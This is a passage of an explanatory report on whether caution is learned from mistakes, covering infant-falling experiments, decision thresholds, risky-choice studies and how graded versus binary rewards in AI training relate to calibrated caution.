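# Learning good judgement from mistakes, in people and in AI systems

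## What does it mean to learn judgement from mistakes?

A common explanation of how people gain good judgement, the ability to choose well when no rule settles the case, is that they learn it from their mistakes. Much of judgement is knowing how careful to be. A cook grabs a hot pan handle, burns a finger, and from then on uses a cloth. Years later he lowers food gently into hot oil and never leaves the oil unattended on the heat, though he has never had an oil fire. The usual explanation is that the burnt finger and a few hundred other small accidents taught him to be careful with hot oil.

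Researchers now apply the same account to artificial intelligence. Yongcan Cao, an engineer at the University of Texas at San Antonio, told UTSA's news service that a baby learning to walk learns from each fall, and that he wants to give AI the same mechanism. AI systems that learn by trial and error often get feedback only when they complete a whole task. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write that people learn when to admit doubt in the "school of hard knocks", whereas developers mostly test language models (AI systems that produce text) with exams on which "I don't know" earns no credit. The full argument goes further than either source, holding that people are careful about disasters because they have had many small accidents, and that AI systems cannot become careful in this way.

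### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Small mistakes are frequent and survivable.
2. Each small mistake raises a person's caution in proportion to what it cost.
3. Small mistakes and large ones share causes.
4. So the caution extends to large mistakes that the person has never made.
5. AI training lacks this proportion, because its feedback has only two values, right and wrong.

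A mistake here is an action or answer that turns out worse than another the agent could have chosen. Its severity is how much harm it does, regardless of how likely or surprising it was. Premise 2 depends on this distinction. For example, a cook who burns himself may become careful because the burn hurt or because he did not expect it. His caution will increase in proportion to the danger only if it depends on how much a burn hurts.

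Premise 3 is easy to accept in general but can fail badly in particular cases. Haste and inattention cause both burnt fingers and oil fires. But a cook who learns from small accidents to run cold water over a burn doesn't learn from them that water thrown on burning oil flashes into steam and sprays the fire across the room.

Premise 4 is a conclusion from premises 2 and 3, and it matters most in practice. Nobody can practise on catastrophes, because a catastrophe is a mistake so harmful or irreversible that it must not happen even once. Premise 5 describes what engineers currently do. It could be true even if premise 2 were false, but then people would lack proportion too and would not differ from AI in this respect. It could also stop being true next year if developers changed the feedback.

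### Three claims about what is necessary

People who argue that judgement comes from mistakes usually quote a saying. Garson, a contributor to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found an early version in an Indiana newspaper of February 1932: "Good Judgment depends mostly on experience and experience usually comes from poor judgment." The better-known form leaves out "mostly" and "usually". According to Popik, in *Good judgment comes from experience—and that comes from bad judgment*, the American general Simon Bolivar Buckner Jr. allegedly told it in 1936, and *Reader's Digest* made it popular in 1945.

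Without those two words the saying slides easily into a claim that mistakes are necessary, and people who make that claim may mean any of three things:

- **The experience claim:** nobody judges well without having dealt with many particular cases. Aristotle held something like this about practical wisdom.
- **The mistakes claim:** experience teaches judgement only if it includes mistakes, whoever makes them.
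- **The first-hand claim:** the mistakes have to be one's own.

Different cooks would be counterexamples to different claims. A cook who has used a cloth ever since seeing a colleague burn a hand is evidence against the first-hand claim, but not against the mistakes claim. A cook who learned to be careful with oil over years of training under a teacher who prevented every accident is evidence against both. A defender of the mistakes claim could reply that her training was full of near misses, events in which harm was possible but did not happen, and that near misses teach in much the same way as accidents. Refuting the experience claim would take a cook who handled hot oil well on the first day, having learned only from books.

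Which claim is true matters a good deal for AI. A language model trains on an enormous quantity of text, including people's accounts of what went wrong for them and why. If mistakes are necessary but other people's will do, this text might supply them. If the mistakes must be first-hand, the model has to make its own errors and get feedback on them, so the quality of that feedback becomes very important.

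### The caution threshold

A short calculation gives "in proportion to what it cost" an exact meaning. Suppose that being right gains 1 point, being wrong costs C points, and holding back scores 0. Someone whose chance of being right is p can expect, on average, to score

p × 1 − (1 − p) × C

by acting. That is more than 0 only when p is greater than C/(1 + C). If a mistake costs as much as success gains, C is 1 and the threshold is 1/2, so it makes sense to act whenever one is more likely right than wrong. If a mistake costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 99/100. Calibrated caution means following this pattern: demanding more certainty before acting the more a mistake would cost.

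At the threshold, the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), are exactly C to 1, so a mistake that is twice as bad requires odds that are twice as good. Percentages make this harder to see when C is large. A C of 99 requires 99% certainty and a C of 9,999 requires 99.99%, which feel nearly the same. A cook who goes wrong once in a hundred times and one who goes wrong once in ten thousand may look equally safe for weeks. This is one reason to wonder how much small accidents can teach a person about how careful to be with large ones.

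Doctors know the rule as the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating the patient and not treating them have the same expected value. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives this probability as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment and H its harm. If the benefit is 1 and the harm is C, the formula becomes C/(1 + C). If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat when the chance of disease is above 10%.

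So caution sometimes means acting before the diagnosis is certain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill and needs quick action, but they want near 100% certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. The danger of untreated malaria makes the benefit of treatment large and the threshold low. The version with C assumes that holding back does no harm. Where that assumption fails, the calculation must include the harm of doing nothing.

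There is some evidence that people behave roughly like this. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, written cases of a blood clot in the lung and of acute leukaemia. In the blood-clot cases, the researchers kept the probability of disease at 50% and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. Fewer participants chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm, as the formula predicts, but a model that mixed the calculation with regret and intuition matched their choices better than the calculation alone. Before the first case, the researchers had told participants the probability above which treatment is justified. The result is decent evidence that doctors can adjust to the stakes when they have the figures, but it doesn't show where they learned to do it.

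Kalai and colleagues propose using the same rule in reverse for AI. The examiner picks a threshold t, announces it with the question, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than t confident. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, which must be a slip, since the formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) sets the penalty first, at 4, and derives a threshold of 80%. If the penalty is 0, so is the threshold, and any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

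All of this assumes that p is accurate. Someone may weigh the consequences perfectly and still act rashly because they feel 99% sure of things that turn out true 80% of the time. Applying the threshold therefore also requires calibrated confidence, meaning stated confidence that matches how often one is right. A single mistake can teach someone about either p or the consequences. The burnt cook may learn that pan handles are hot more often than he had assumed, or that burns hurt more. Premise 2 is about the second lesson.

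### How training gives feedback to an AI model

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of this training. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. A language model is typically trained to predict the next word of a passage. Post-training then refines the model. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The system's policy is its rule for choosing, given as a probability for each action.

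Premise 5 is about the reward. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program that checks the answer. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the reward as typically 1 for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for an incorrect one, based only on the final result. This feedback is binary, meaning it has two values, so it fits the premise well. Pretraining fits the premise badly, because the size of each correction depends on how improbable the model had rated the word that actually came next. A model has therefore received a great deal of feedback that varies by degree before it receives any reward.

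The reward does not have to be binary either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends continuous rewards wherever a developer can devise them. When every attempt at a hard task scores 0, the algorithm has no information about how to improve the model, and partial marks provide some. This reason has little to do with danger, but it shows that Premise 5 describes a common practice that a developer with a motive can change. Even so, a reward with many possible values may still leave out harm altogether.

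### Four ways to grade a mistake

A graded signal is feedback that varies with the size, kind or cause of a mistake. It can reflect confidence, severity or closeness to the right answer, or it can explain the cause, and a developer can have any one of these without the others. Suppose someone asks a model how hot the oil should be for frying chips, and the right answer is about 180 °C.

Grading by confidence penalizes a wrong temperature more if the model gave it as certain than if it gave it as a guess. *CalibraRL* (2026) does this for systems that look up documents before answering. An answer scores +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, minus a penalty. The penalty is the squared gap between the model's confidence and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer scores −1.81 at 90% confidence and −1.04 at 20%. The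 score doesn't account for the harm that either answer might do.

When answers are graded by closeness, 185 °C earns nearly full marks and 280 °C earns few. Giving partial credit for sound working is a similar kind of grading. *SEVA* (2026) trains a model to check factual claims against sources, using a reward that separates four levels of quality instead of the usual two in a binary reward. Good reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict gets 0.63 instead of 0, and a lucky guess no longer gets full marks.

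An explanation of what caused a mistake is another type of feedback, and it need not be a number. A model that answers 350 °C may have taken the figure from an American recipe that uses Fahrenheit, and a correction that explained this would apply to every other recipe where the same confusion is possible. Similarly, Do Rosario and colleagues sort the failures of document-reading systems by whether the search missed the passage with the answer, or found it and the model failed to use it. The two faults need different repairs, and marking an answer "wrong" does not distinguish them. This diagnosis is meant for engineers, and no model in the study trained on it.

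In the threshold formula, C stands for the severity of a mistake, which can differ greatly from how far the answer is from the correct one. If the right oil temperature is 180 °C, answers of 80 °C and 280 °C are both 100 degrees out, but oil at 80 °C makes soggy chips, while oil at 280 °C smokes and is getting close to catching fire. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not distinguish errors of different magnitudes. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the people using it. A flat penalty of 4 points, such as Do Rosario and colleagues chose, makes a wrong answer score worse than no answer, but it penalises an error that leads to soggy chips as much as one that leads to a kitchen fire.

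## Do small mistakes make people careful in proportion to the danger?

Learning to walk is a good test of the first two premises, that small mistakes are frequent and survivable and that each one makes a person more careful in proportion to the harm it caused. Infants fall many times a day, and psychologists can count the falls and then measure how careful the same infants are at the edge of a drop. Much of this research comes from Karen Adolph's psychology laboratory at New York University.

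*The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that 12-month-olds who are experienced crawlers fall 17 times an hour, while those who have just begun to walk fall 32 times an hour. The new walkers also take more than twice as many steps (1,456 an hour against 636), so both groups fall roughly once every 40 steps.

Hardly any of these falls do harm, because infants are light, slow and close to the ground. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a "pyramid of pain". The falls that nobody remarks on form its base and make up more than 90% of the total. Higher up, about 30% of infants have had a fall their parents still remember months later, 3% have had one needing medical attention, and 0.0003% die from one. If frequent, survivable mistakes make people careful, infants are very well placed to learn.

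### New walkers at the edge of a drop-off

Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, tested 30 infants on a raised platform. An assistant could lower a second platform next to it to create a drop of 0 to 90 cm. Eleven infants were 12-month-olds who had been crawling for 4.3 months on average and could not yet walk. Ten were 12-month-olds who had been walking for about six weeks. Nine were 18-month-olds who had been walking for more than five months. An experimenter stayed beside each infant to catch them if they fell.

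Infants differ in the drops they can manage, so the researchers first found the largest drop that each infant could manage on at least two tries out of three. This limit averaged 12 cm for the crawlers, 16 cm for the older walkers and 5 cm for the new walkers. They then tested each infant at the limit, on drops 6 cm smaller and 6 cm larger, and on drops of 1 cm and 90 cm. The mother stood on the far side. She encouraged her child to come down in one set of trials and told the child to stay put in the other, using whatever words and gestures came naturally.

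At drops 6 cm beyond their limit, the new walkers stepped over the edge on 55% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 64% when their mothers discouraged them. At the 90 cm drop, the figures were 45% and 30%. The experienced crawlers and experienced walkers rarely tried either drop in their usual posture, whatever their mothers said. Many found another way down, such as backing over the edge feet first.

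Ten new walkers is a small group, but six of them walked off the 90 cm drop, so the result wasn't produced by one or two reckless children. Kretch and Adolph's *Cliff or Step?* (2012), an earlier experiment with the same kind of apparatus, found a similar rate of 63% among new walkers. Adults in that experiment always beckoned the infants down with toys and snacks, which might have explained their behaviour. The later experiment rules that out as the main explanation, because mothers discouraged their infants.

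The new walkers already had experience of moving around and falling. They had been crawling for about three and a half months before the test, which did not differ statistically from the careful crawlers' experience. At 17 falls an hour, an hour of active crawling a day over that period would add up to about 1,800 falls. The new walkers did not apply whatever those falls had taught them about edges when they walked.

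Infants also have to learn to judge slopes again when they start walking. *Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000) summarises a study in which Adolph followed infants for months on a walkway that could tilt up to 36 degrees. In their first weeks of crawling, the infants plunged headfirst down slopes much too steep for them. By their last weeks, they crawled down the safe slopes and slid down or avoided the others. Once they learned to walk, they walked straight off the slopes they had recently refused. Learning to judge slopes on foot took them just as long as it had on hands and knees. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda write that when experimenters set new walkers down in a crawling position at the top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants stood up, walked over the edge and fell.

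### Whether the falls did the teaching

Infants eventually become careful in each posture, and they fall throughout that time, but Adolph's slope study suggests that falling on slopes does little to improve their judgement of slopes. One group practised on the laboratory's slopes every few weeks for months and tumbled down them. A control group, matched for age and for time spent crawling and walking, did not have this practice. None of the infants met slopes elsewhere, yet the control infants judged the slopes about as well as those who had practised.

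To look more directly for learning from falls, Adolph tested 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap 76 cm deep, with a toy on the far side. Each infant faced the gap both sitting, which they had done for about 104 days, and crawling, which they had done for about 45. They judged their reach well when sitting and fell on only 19% of the trials with risky gaps, compared with 61% when crawling. Six of them tried to crawl across every gap, including one 90 cm wide.

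Whenever an infant fell at the first attempt on a gap of a given size, the experimenter immediately presented the same gap again, when anything the infant had learned about it from the fall should have shown. The infant tried to cross again on 88% of these repeat trials. Most of the infants had fussed slightly when they fell, so falling was at least mildly unpleasant. Minor falls at home made no difference either, and a second experiment with 17 other infants replicated all these results.

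While sitting, the infants avoided gaps that were too wide for them. If they had been relying on the experimenter to catch them, or had come to treat falling as a game, they should have been equally reckless in both postures.

Infants seem to learn no more from falls at play than from falls in the laboratory. Two members of Ossmy's team had earlier filmed 138 infants aged 13 to 19 months in a playroom and recorded 563 falls. The infants fussed after 4% of the falls, and their caregivers showed concern after 8%. The infants were playing again within seconds. They moved as much as before and went back to the objects and raised surfaces involved in their falls.

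A defender of premise 2 could say that infants who fall, get up and carry on are behaving as the premise predicts. If caution rises in proportion to harm, a fall that does almost no harm should hardly raise it. I think this reply saves the premise but makes it useless to the wider argument, which needs small mistakes to add up to substantial caution. Either the small lessons add up, in which case infants with months of falls behind them should not walk off a 90 cm drop, or they don't, and the caution must come from something else.

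Psychologists disagree about what infants learn from crawling that makes them avoid drops. The classic experiment uses a "visual cliff", a sheet of safety glass over a deep drop, so that infants see a cliff but can't fall off it. In a 1984 study that Adolph cites, 35% of infants who had been crawling for 11 days avoided the glass, compared with 65% of those who had been crawling for 41 days. All of them were about eight months old, so the difference came from experience, not age.

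One explanation is that moving around makes infants afraid of heights. Researchers from Berkeley and Doshisha University in Kyoto studied this in infants who could not yet crawl, some of whom spent 15 days learning to drive a motorised go-cart. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights*, the research suggests that infants start to avoid heights once they have more experience of moving around on their own. But *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that there is no compelling evidence of such fear, and that infants stay back from an edge because they can see that their bodies can't manage the drop. *Fear in Infancy* (LoBue and Adolph, 2019) also challenges the idea that infants fear snakes, spiders and strangers.

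Neither side thinks that falls explain why infants become wary of heights. Infants start to avoid drop-offs at around nine months, and the Association for Psychological Science's *How Do Babies Learn to Be Wary of Heights?* says that their experiences with falls don't account for the change. Near misses do not seem to explain it either, though some psychologists had proposed that infants learn from peering over edges and from parents grabbing them just in time. Adolph found no relation between near-falls from heights and how well infants avoided risky gaps.

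### Caution about falling, but not about how far

Premise 2 also includes the claim that caution is proportional to harm. In the threshold formula, someone may hold back because p, the chance of success, is low or because C, the harm from a mistake, is high. Most experiments on falling can't separate these two reasons, because a steeper slope is both harder to walk down and more painful to fall down.

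Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph separately varied how likely infants were to fall, by changing the width of a bridge, and how bad a fall would be, by changing the drop below it. In *Toddlers are afraid of falling but not of heights*, Jarrett (2013) reports that they asked 37 infants aged 14 months to walk across a 76 cm gap. The drop was either 17 cm, about knee height, or 71 cm, nearly the infants' own height.

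The infants were more careful on narrower bridges. They hesitated, felt their way, walked more slowly and sometimes refused to cross. But the depth of the drop made no difference to how they crossed. They could see the difference in depth, because infants who refused a narrow bridge would climb down into the shallow drop but not the deep one. Crawling 11-month-olds behaved similarly. These infants adjusted to p and ignored C, at least within this range of heights, which is the opposite of what premise 2 needs. Adults do take height into account, and Kretch and Adolph call it an open question how and when people come to understand that a longer fall means a harder landing.

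Slightly older infants respond to some differences in how bad a mistake would be. In *What Infants Know and What They Do*, Franchak and Adolph (2012) had 17-month-olds walk through openings of different widths. Some infants risked only getting stuck between two surfaces. For others, one side of the opening was the edge of a table, so they could fall off if they misjudged the width. The infants who could only get stuck did so on more than 80% of trials, according to The Psychologist, while those who could fall chose accurately. Separate measures of perception gave equivalent results in both groups, so the infants who got stuck could judge whether they would fit just as well as the others but were more willing to try.

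This is good evidence that 17-month-olds demand more certainty when a mistake has a worse consequence. It is hard to reconcile with the bridge results unless infants acquire this sensitivity between 14 and 17 months, or they distinguish kinds of mishap before degrees of the same mishap. The second explanation would fit the cook in the previous section, who might know that burns are worse than spills without knowing how much worse a large burn is than a small one. Under either explanation, the experiment does not show that the infants had learned the difference from earlier accidents.

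Younger infants may notice depth when somebody else is in danger, but the evidence is weak. In *Dangerous Ground*, researchers showed 10-month-olds a character choosing between a deep trench and a shallow one. The infants looked longer when it chose the deep one (25 seconds against 20), which usually indicates surprise. When the researchers repeated the test online with another group of 10-month-olds, they found no such difference.

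Experiments with water show more clearly that judging one's balance is different from judging danger. *Infant Drowning Prevention* reviews studies in which Burnay and colleagues let infants approach deep water by an abrupt edge or a gentle slope. At the edge, 30% of 102 infants fell in. On the slope, which led down at 10 degrees into water 75 cm deep, 62% of 77 infants kept going until the water reached their chins. Infants with more experience of crawling or walking were no more likely to stop. The first group lived in Portugal and the second in New Zealand, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, a gentle slope is easy to walk down, and infants who are good at judging their balance would have no reason to stop unless they knew the water was dangerous. Months of moving around had not taught them that.

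### A robot that fell without penalty

Perhaps infants would learn more from falls that hurt more. Researchers cannot raise the same infant twice to test this, so Ossmy and colleagues used a simulated robot. They recorded the winding routes that 75 infants aged 15 months walked during free play and combined them into five training paths, each an hour long. The robot was modelled on a two-legged machine 57 cm tall. As it followed a path, an algorithm adjusted 24 settings of its walk, such as how high it lifted its feet and how long a step took, to increase its total reward.

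The robot earned points for the distance it covered towards each destination, and more if it arrived early. It lost points for overshooting when it was supposed to stop. It also lost 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500 points for a fall, depending on the condition. The standard penalty in earlier work with the robot was 5. The researchers ran 100 simulations for every combination of training path, penalty and test path, or 12,500 in all.

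The robots trained with no penalty for falling walked farthest and improved most, both on the path they had trained on and on new paths. Those trained with the 500-point penalty did worst. In eight of the ten comparisons between pairs of penalties, the lower penalty helped more on new paths than on familiar ones. One of the two performance measures deducted the standard 5 points for falls during the test, and the robots trained without a penalty scored highest on that measure too.

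Even without a penalty for falling, a fall interrupted the robot's walk, so it reached its destination later and received less reward. The algorithm could therefore still learn that falling was bad, to a degree that reflected the walking time lost. In the simulations, adding a penalty on top of this lost reward made the robot worse at walking.

The effect is also small. Based on the reported statistics, the size of the penalty accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in how far the robots walked on familiar paths. Such a slight difference shows up reliably because there were thousands of runs.

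Their explanation for infants is that a low penalty keeps them motivated to practise. That is plausible for a child, but the simulated robot had no motivation to lose, so its result must have another cause. They also suggest that a high penalty leads the robot to avoid certain movements. A robot that loses 500 points for each fall may settle on a walk that keeps it upright on the training path and never discover one that would carry it farther and work in more places.

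The simulations are only indirect evidence about premise 2. In any one run, the robot lost the same number of points for every fall, however it landed. The researchers compared flat penalties of different sizes but did not try one that grew with the seriousness of the fall. They note that infants' real falls vary much more than this. The robot was also learning to walk well, and had no cliff to avoid. Testing whether graded penalties produce calibrated caution would require a different experiment.

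### When repeated errors do teach

People do learn from some mistakes, and under the right conditions these can include falls. In *Learning from falling*, Joh and Adolph (2006) had children and adults walk across a surface that included a foam pit with clear visual markings. Everyone fell in on the first trial. Adults learned to avoid the pit after one fall. Children in all five age groups, from 15 to 39 months, generally needed several, although the number who learned from one rose with age. On the trial when they first avoided the pit, the children explored much more and tried other ways across. They showed little distress throughout, so people can learn from a mistake without being very upset by it.

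Adolph's laboratory followed younger infants with a foam pit from 10.5 to 15 months of age. Some infants consistently avoided the pit, and carried part of what they had learned over from crawling to walking. Others kept falling into it session after session, but their exploration, movement and emotional reactions changed compared with trials on solid ground. They seem to have learned that the pit was there and that falling into it was harmless, or even fun. By the definition of calibrated caution, walking into a harmless pit is a sensible choice.

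Children learn about a foam pit from falling, even though falls during play do not change where they go. Consistency probably explains much of the difference. The pit looks the same every time and always gives way. In a playroom, as Ossmy and colleagues point out, most falls come from the infant's own body or movements, such as weak legs, a turn of the head or one foot catching the other. These falls happen in all sorts of places, so an infant who avoided every place where they had fallen would end up avoiding most of the room.

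Research on adults' movements supports the idea that people learn more from consistent errors. In a 2014 experiment, David Herzfeld, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, asked people to steer a dot to a target with a robotic arm they couldn't see. According to Science News Explores' *Mistakes*, the researchers made the dot travel slightly more or less than the arm. People corrected for the error a little more with every attempt when it went the same way each time, but ignored it when it kept changing direction.

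How much a person learns from an error depends on more than its size. Suppose someone overshoots by 10 mm. If they have overshot on the last five attempts, they have good reason to aim shorter. If they have alternated between overshooting and undershooting, they can infer little from the same 10 mm error, and a correction might make the next attempt worse. One can write the correction as r × e, where e is the error and r is the rate at which the person learns from it. Herzfeld found that r depends on previous errors.

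In a second experiment he rotated the dot's movement by 30 degrees, clockwise for one group and anticlockwise for the other, and then removed the rotation. In the last phase, he gave both groups the anticlockwise rotation. Both improved, including the clockwise group, which had not experienced that rotation before. When the clockwise rotation stopped, this group kept compensating for it and so made errors in the opposite direction. They could then draw on those errors when the anticlockwise rotation began. A long pause between the first two phases removed the benefit.

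The comparison with infants has limits, because the gap experiment may not have given them enough repetition to learn. The infants still tried to cross a gap when the experimenter repeated it immediately, but they got only one such repeat at each gap size. Even much older children needed several falls into the foam pit.

There is also some evidence that people become more cautious after bigger errors. An article in The Conversation describes an experiment in which humans and monkeys watched a noisy pattern of moving dots and judged its overall direction. Both slowed down after mistakes, which psychologists call post-error slowing, and slowed down more after larger ones. This looks very much like demanding more certainty before acting. However, the information they gathered in the extra time was of low quality, so slowing down helped their next answer less than one might expect.

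This is the closest that any of this research comes to the proportional response in premise 2, but the response was proportional to the size of the error rather than the danger. In both experiments, a larger error meant an answer or movement farther from the correct one, and no one is harmed when a person misjudges the movement of dots or misses a target on a screen.

People born unable to feel pain seem to offer a more direct test, since their accidents don't hurt. They injure themselves often, especially as children. This may be because pain teaches other people to be careful, but pain also makes a person let go of a hot pan. A child who feels nothing holds on and gets a worse burn, and this would be true even if pain taught nobody anything about the next pan. A high injury rate is therefore not enough to show that pain teaches people to be careful. Researchers would also have to compare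 how these children behave after an injury with how other children behave after a similar one.

### What experience teaches

Time spent moving around predicts which infants will be careful, but falls don't. Adolph concludes that infants become careful through uneventful everyday experience of keeping their balance in a particular posture. An infant sitting, crawling or walking on an ordinary floor sways constantly, and learns how far they can sway before they tip over. That distance differs between postures, because the body pivots around the hips when sitting, the wrists when crawling and the ankles when walking. This would explain why expert crawlers have to learn their limits again when they start walking.

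Within a posture, infants' learning is surprisingly flexible. Their bodies and skills change so much from week to week that a slope that was too steep last week may be safe today. If they had memorised which slopes were dangerous, they would often be wrong, yet their judgement keeps improving. They seem to be learning how to find out whether they can keep their balance on an unfamiliar surface, which is a fair example of the kind of judgement this report is about.

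Infants also learn when to distrust their own judgement. In the drop-off experiment, the 18-month-olds followed their mothers' advice only at the borderline drop, where they could not tell for themselves whether it was safe. In an earlier experiment that Karasik and colleagues describe, researchers put 18-month-olds in slippery Teflon-soled shoes. The infants then treated even shallow slopes as uncertain and deferred to their mothers on those too. The new walkers did not use their mothers' advice selectively. Karasik and colleagues suggest that they could not see the danger and did not realise that they didn't know, so their confidence was poorly calibrated and they lacked caution.

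These findings all concern p in the threshold formula. Experience makes infants better at estimating whether they will succeed and at recognising when their estimate is poor. The research on walking contains much less evidence that experience teaches them C, how bad failure would be, and the bridge and water-slope studies suggest that for a long time it doesn't.

A defender of the mistakes claim could still reasonably reply that "uneventful" experience is full of tiny errors. An infant who leans slightly too far and pulls back has made and corrected an error, and infants who walk more also wobble more. The studies counted falls and near-falls from heights, and they can't separate the effect of thousands of good steps from that of thousands of small wobbles. It is quite possible that infants learn balance from error. But a wobble does no harm, so whatever an infant learns from it cannot be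 in proportion to harm.

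## Does experience of small mistakes prepare people for large ones?

A burnt finger will make a cook careful with hot oil only if his caution carries over from small mistakes to large ones (premise 4). It is supposed to carry over because small and large mistakes share causes (premise 3). The infants who walked off drops after months of falling count against premise 4, but adults can reason about dangers in ways that infants can't. Psychologists have tested adults with gambles in which a large loss is rare, and safety researchers have looked for shared causes in accident records.

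### Learning the odds by trying

A sure loss of 3 is slightly better than a 10% chance of losing 32, because the gamble loses 3.2 on average. Many choices about safety are similar. Leaving hot oil unattended usually does no harm but very occasionally does a great deal, while staying by the stove takes a little time every day.

Psychologists can present a risky choice in two ways. In a decision from description, people read the odds. In a decision from experience, they learn what each option does by trying it. Usually they see two buttons on a screen, and each click shows one outcome drawn at random from that option. In the most common version, the clicks are free, and people click as often as they like before making the one choice that counts.

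Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave people this choice in an experiment published in 2004. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later combined 80 datasets from similar experiments, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They measured how much more often people chose as if a rare outcome hardly mattered when they had learned about it from experience rather than from a description. This difference, the description-experience gap, averaged 9.7 percentage points on a simple measure and 13.4 on one derived from a standard theory of choice.

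The average combines two types of choice with very different gaps. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, the gap was about 20 points. When both options were risky, it nearly vanished on the simple measure. Being careful usually means choosing something safe over something risky, so the larger figure matters more here. In choices between a risky option and a safe one, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer, which suggests that everyday experience may not prepare people well for a catastrophe.

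People seem to learn little from clicks even when the losses are real. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) compares the free-click experiments with others in which every click counted towards the person's winnings or losses. For choices between a risky and a safe option, the gap was 18.7 points with free clicks and 22.7 when every click counted.

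### Why small samples mislead

The main cause of the gap is simple arithmetic. Each try at the gamble has a 90% chance of missing the loss of 32, so the chance that ten tries all miss it is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

About a third of people who try the gamble ten times will therefore never see the loss, and the gamble will seem to them to carry no risk. Another 39% will see it once and get the right impression. The remaining 26% will see it at least twice and should think the gamble worse than it is. Averaging everyone's experience would give the right odds, but more people see the loss too rarely than too often.

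Most people stop well before they have a good sample. In choices between a risky and a safe option, Wulff and colleagues found that people clicked a median of 14 times in total across the two buttons. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time. In 36% of all the choices where people decided for themselves when to stop, they missed at least one possible outcome.

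People mostly used the evidence they had sensibly. When they had not seen one of the possible outcomes, they chose the option with the better average among their own clicks 89% of the time. Their mistakes came from the sample, so thinking harder about it would not have helped. They needed more experience, or someone to tell them the odds.

Nobody can get enough experience with disasters. Suppose a cook has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire each time he leaves hot oil unattended. If he does it once a day for 20 years, he has a 48% chance of never starting one. In that case, he will have done it 7,300 times without a fire, and all his experience will suggest that it is safe.

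A defender of the original argument could fairly object that this cook has made no small mistakes, or none that he noticed, since clicking a button and losing nothing is hardly like burning a finger. The gambles therefore show only that experience without the large loss is a poor guide to the large loss. If small mistakes add information, it must be because they share a cause with the large one, as when fat spits out of a pan that is getting too hot. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 3.

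### When people have seen the large loss

Small samples don't fully explain the gap. Researchers have tried to remove this problem by, for example, making people click 100 times or controlling the draws so that what people saw matched the true odds. The gap still averaged 14.8 points across these studies, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Some of the methods also changed the task in other ways, such as by no longer letting people decide when to stop.

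Wulff and colleagues therefore searched their data for choices in which the outcomes people saw from their own clicks happened to match the true odds to within a tenth, and found 3,681. Six gambles had enough of these choices to examine separately, and five of them showed the gap. People who have seen a rare outcome about as often as the odds predict still seem to give it less weight than people who have read about it. One possible explanation is that they rely on the most recent outcomes, but the evidence is mixed. Of 21 studies, ten found such an effect, nine found none and two found that early outcomes counted for more.

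Nothing so far depends on how bad the rare outcome is, which is what premise 2 is about. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested whether people give a rare outcome more weight when it is also extreme, meaning the best or worst in the experiment. They had 250 students choose repeatedly between pictures of doors and showed them the outcomes of both doors after each choice. One group chose between a sure loss of 4 and a 10% chance of losing 40, the worst outcome on offer. In the second half of the experiment, after well over a hundred choices, they still took the gamble 79% of the time.

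For comparison, another group chose between a sure gain of 36 and a gamble that paid 40 but had a 10% chance of paying nothing. The rare outcome was again the disappointing one, but it was not extreme, and people gambled 91% of the time. An extreme rare outcome therefore made people somewhat more careful, lowering the gambling rate by 12 percentage points. Part of this drop could reflect a difference between gains and losses, although the researchers found a similar effect when the rare outcome was the better one. In both cases, the gamble and the sure option were worth the same on average, so gambling was not a mistake. But if a loss of 40 had made people cautious, they would probably not have preferred the gamble so strongly.

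Mason and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simple model of memory in which a person recalls three past outcomes at random and picks the option with the better average. Three recalled outcomes will not include an event with a 10% chance 73% of the time, no matter how many times the person has experienced it. Making extreme outcomes slightly easier to recall makes the model slightly more cautious, as the students were. If people's memories work anything like this, a large loss leaves a stronger impression than a small one, but its rarity matters more.

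Experience can also make people more careful than a description does. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) had students choose between a sure loss of 20 points and an even chance of losing 40 or nothing. The students gambled less when they had learned the odds from experience than when they had read them. So people seem to learn caution from a loss that happens half the time, but they learn too little from one that happens a tenth of the time. This is a problem for premise 4, which depends on frequent losses teaching people caution about rare ones.

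### Near misses

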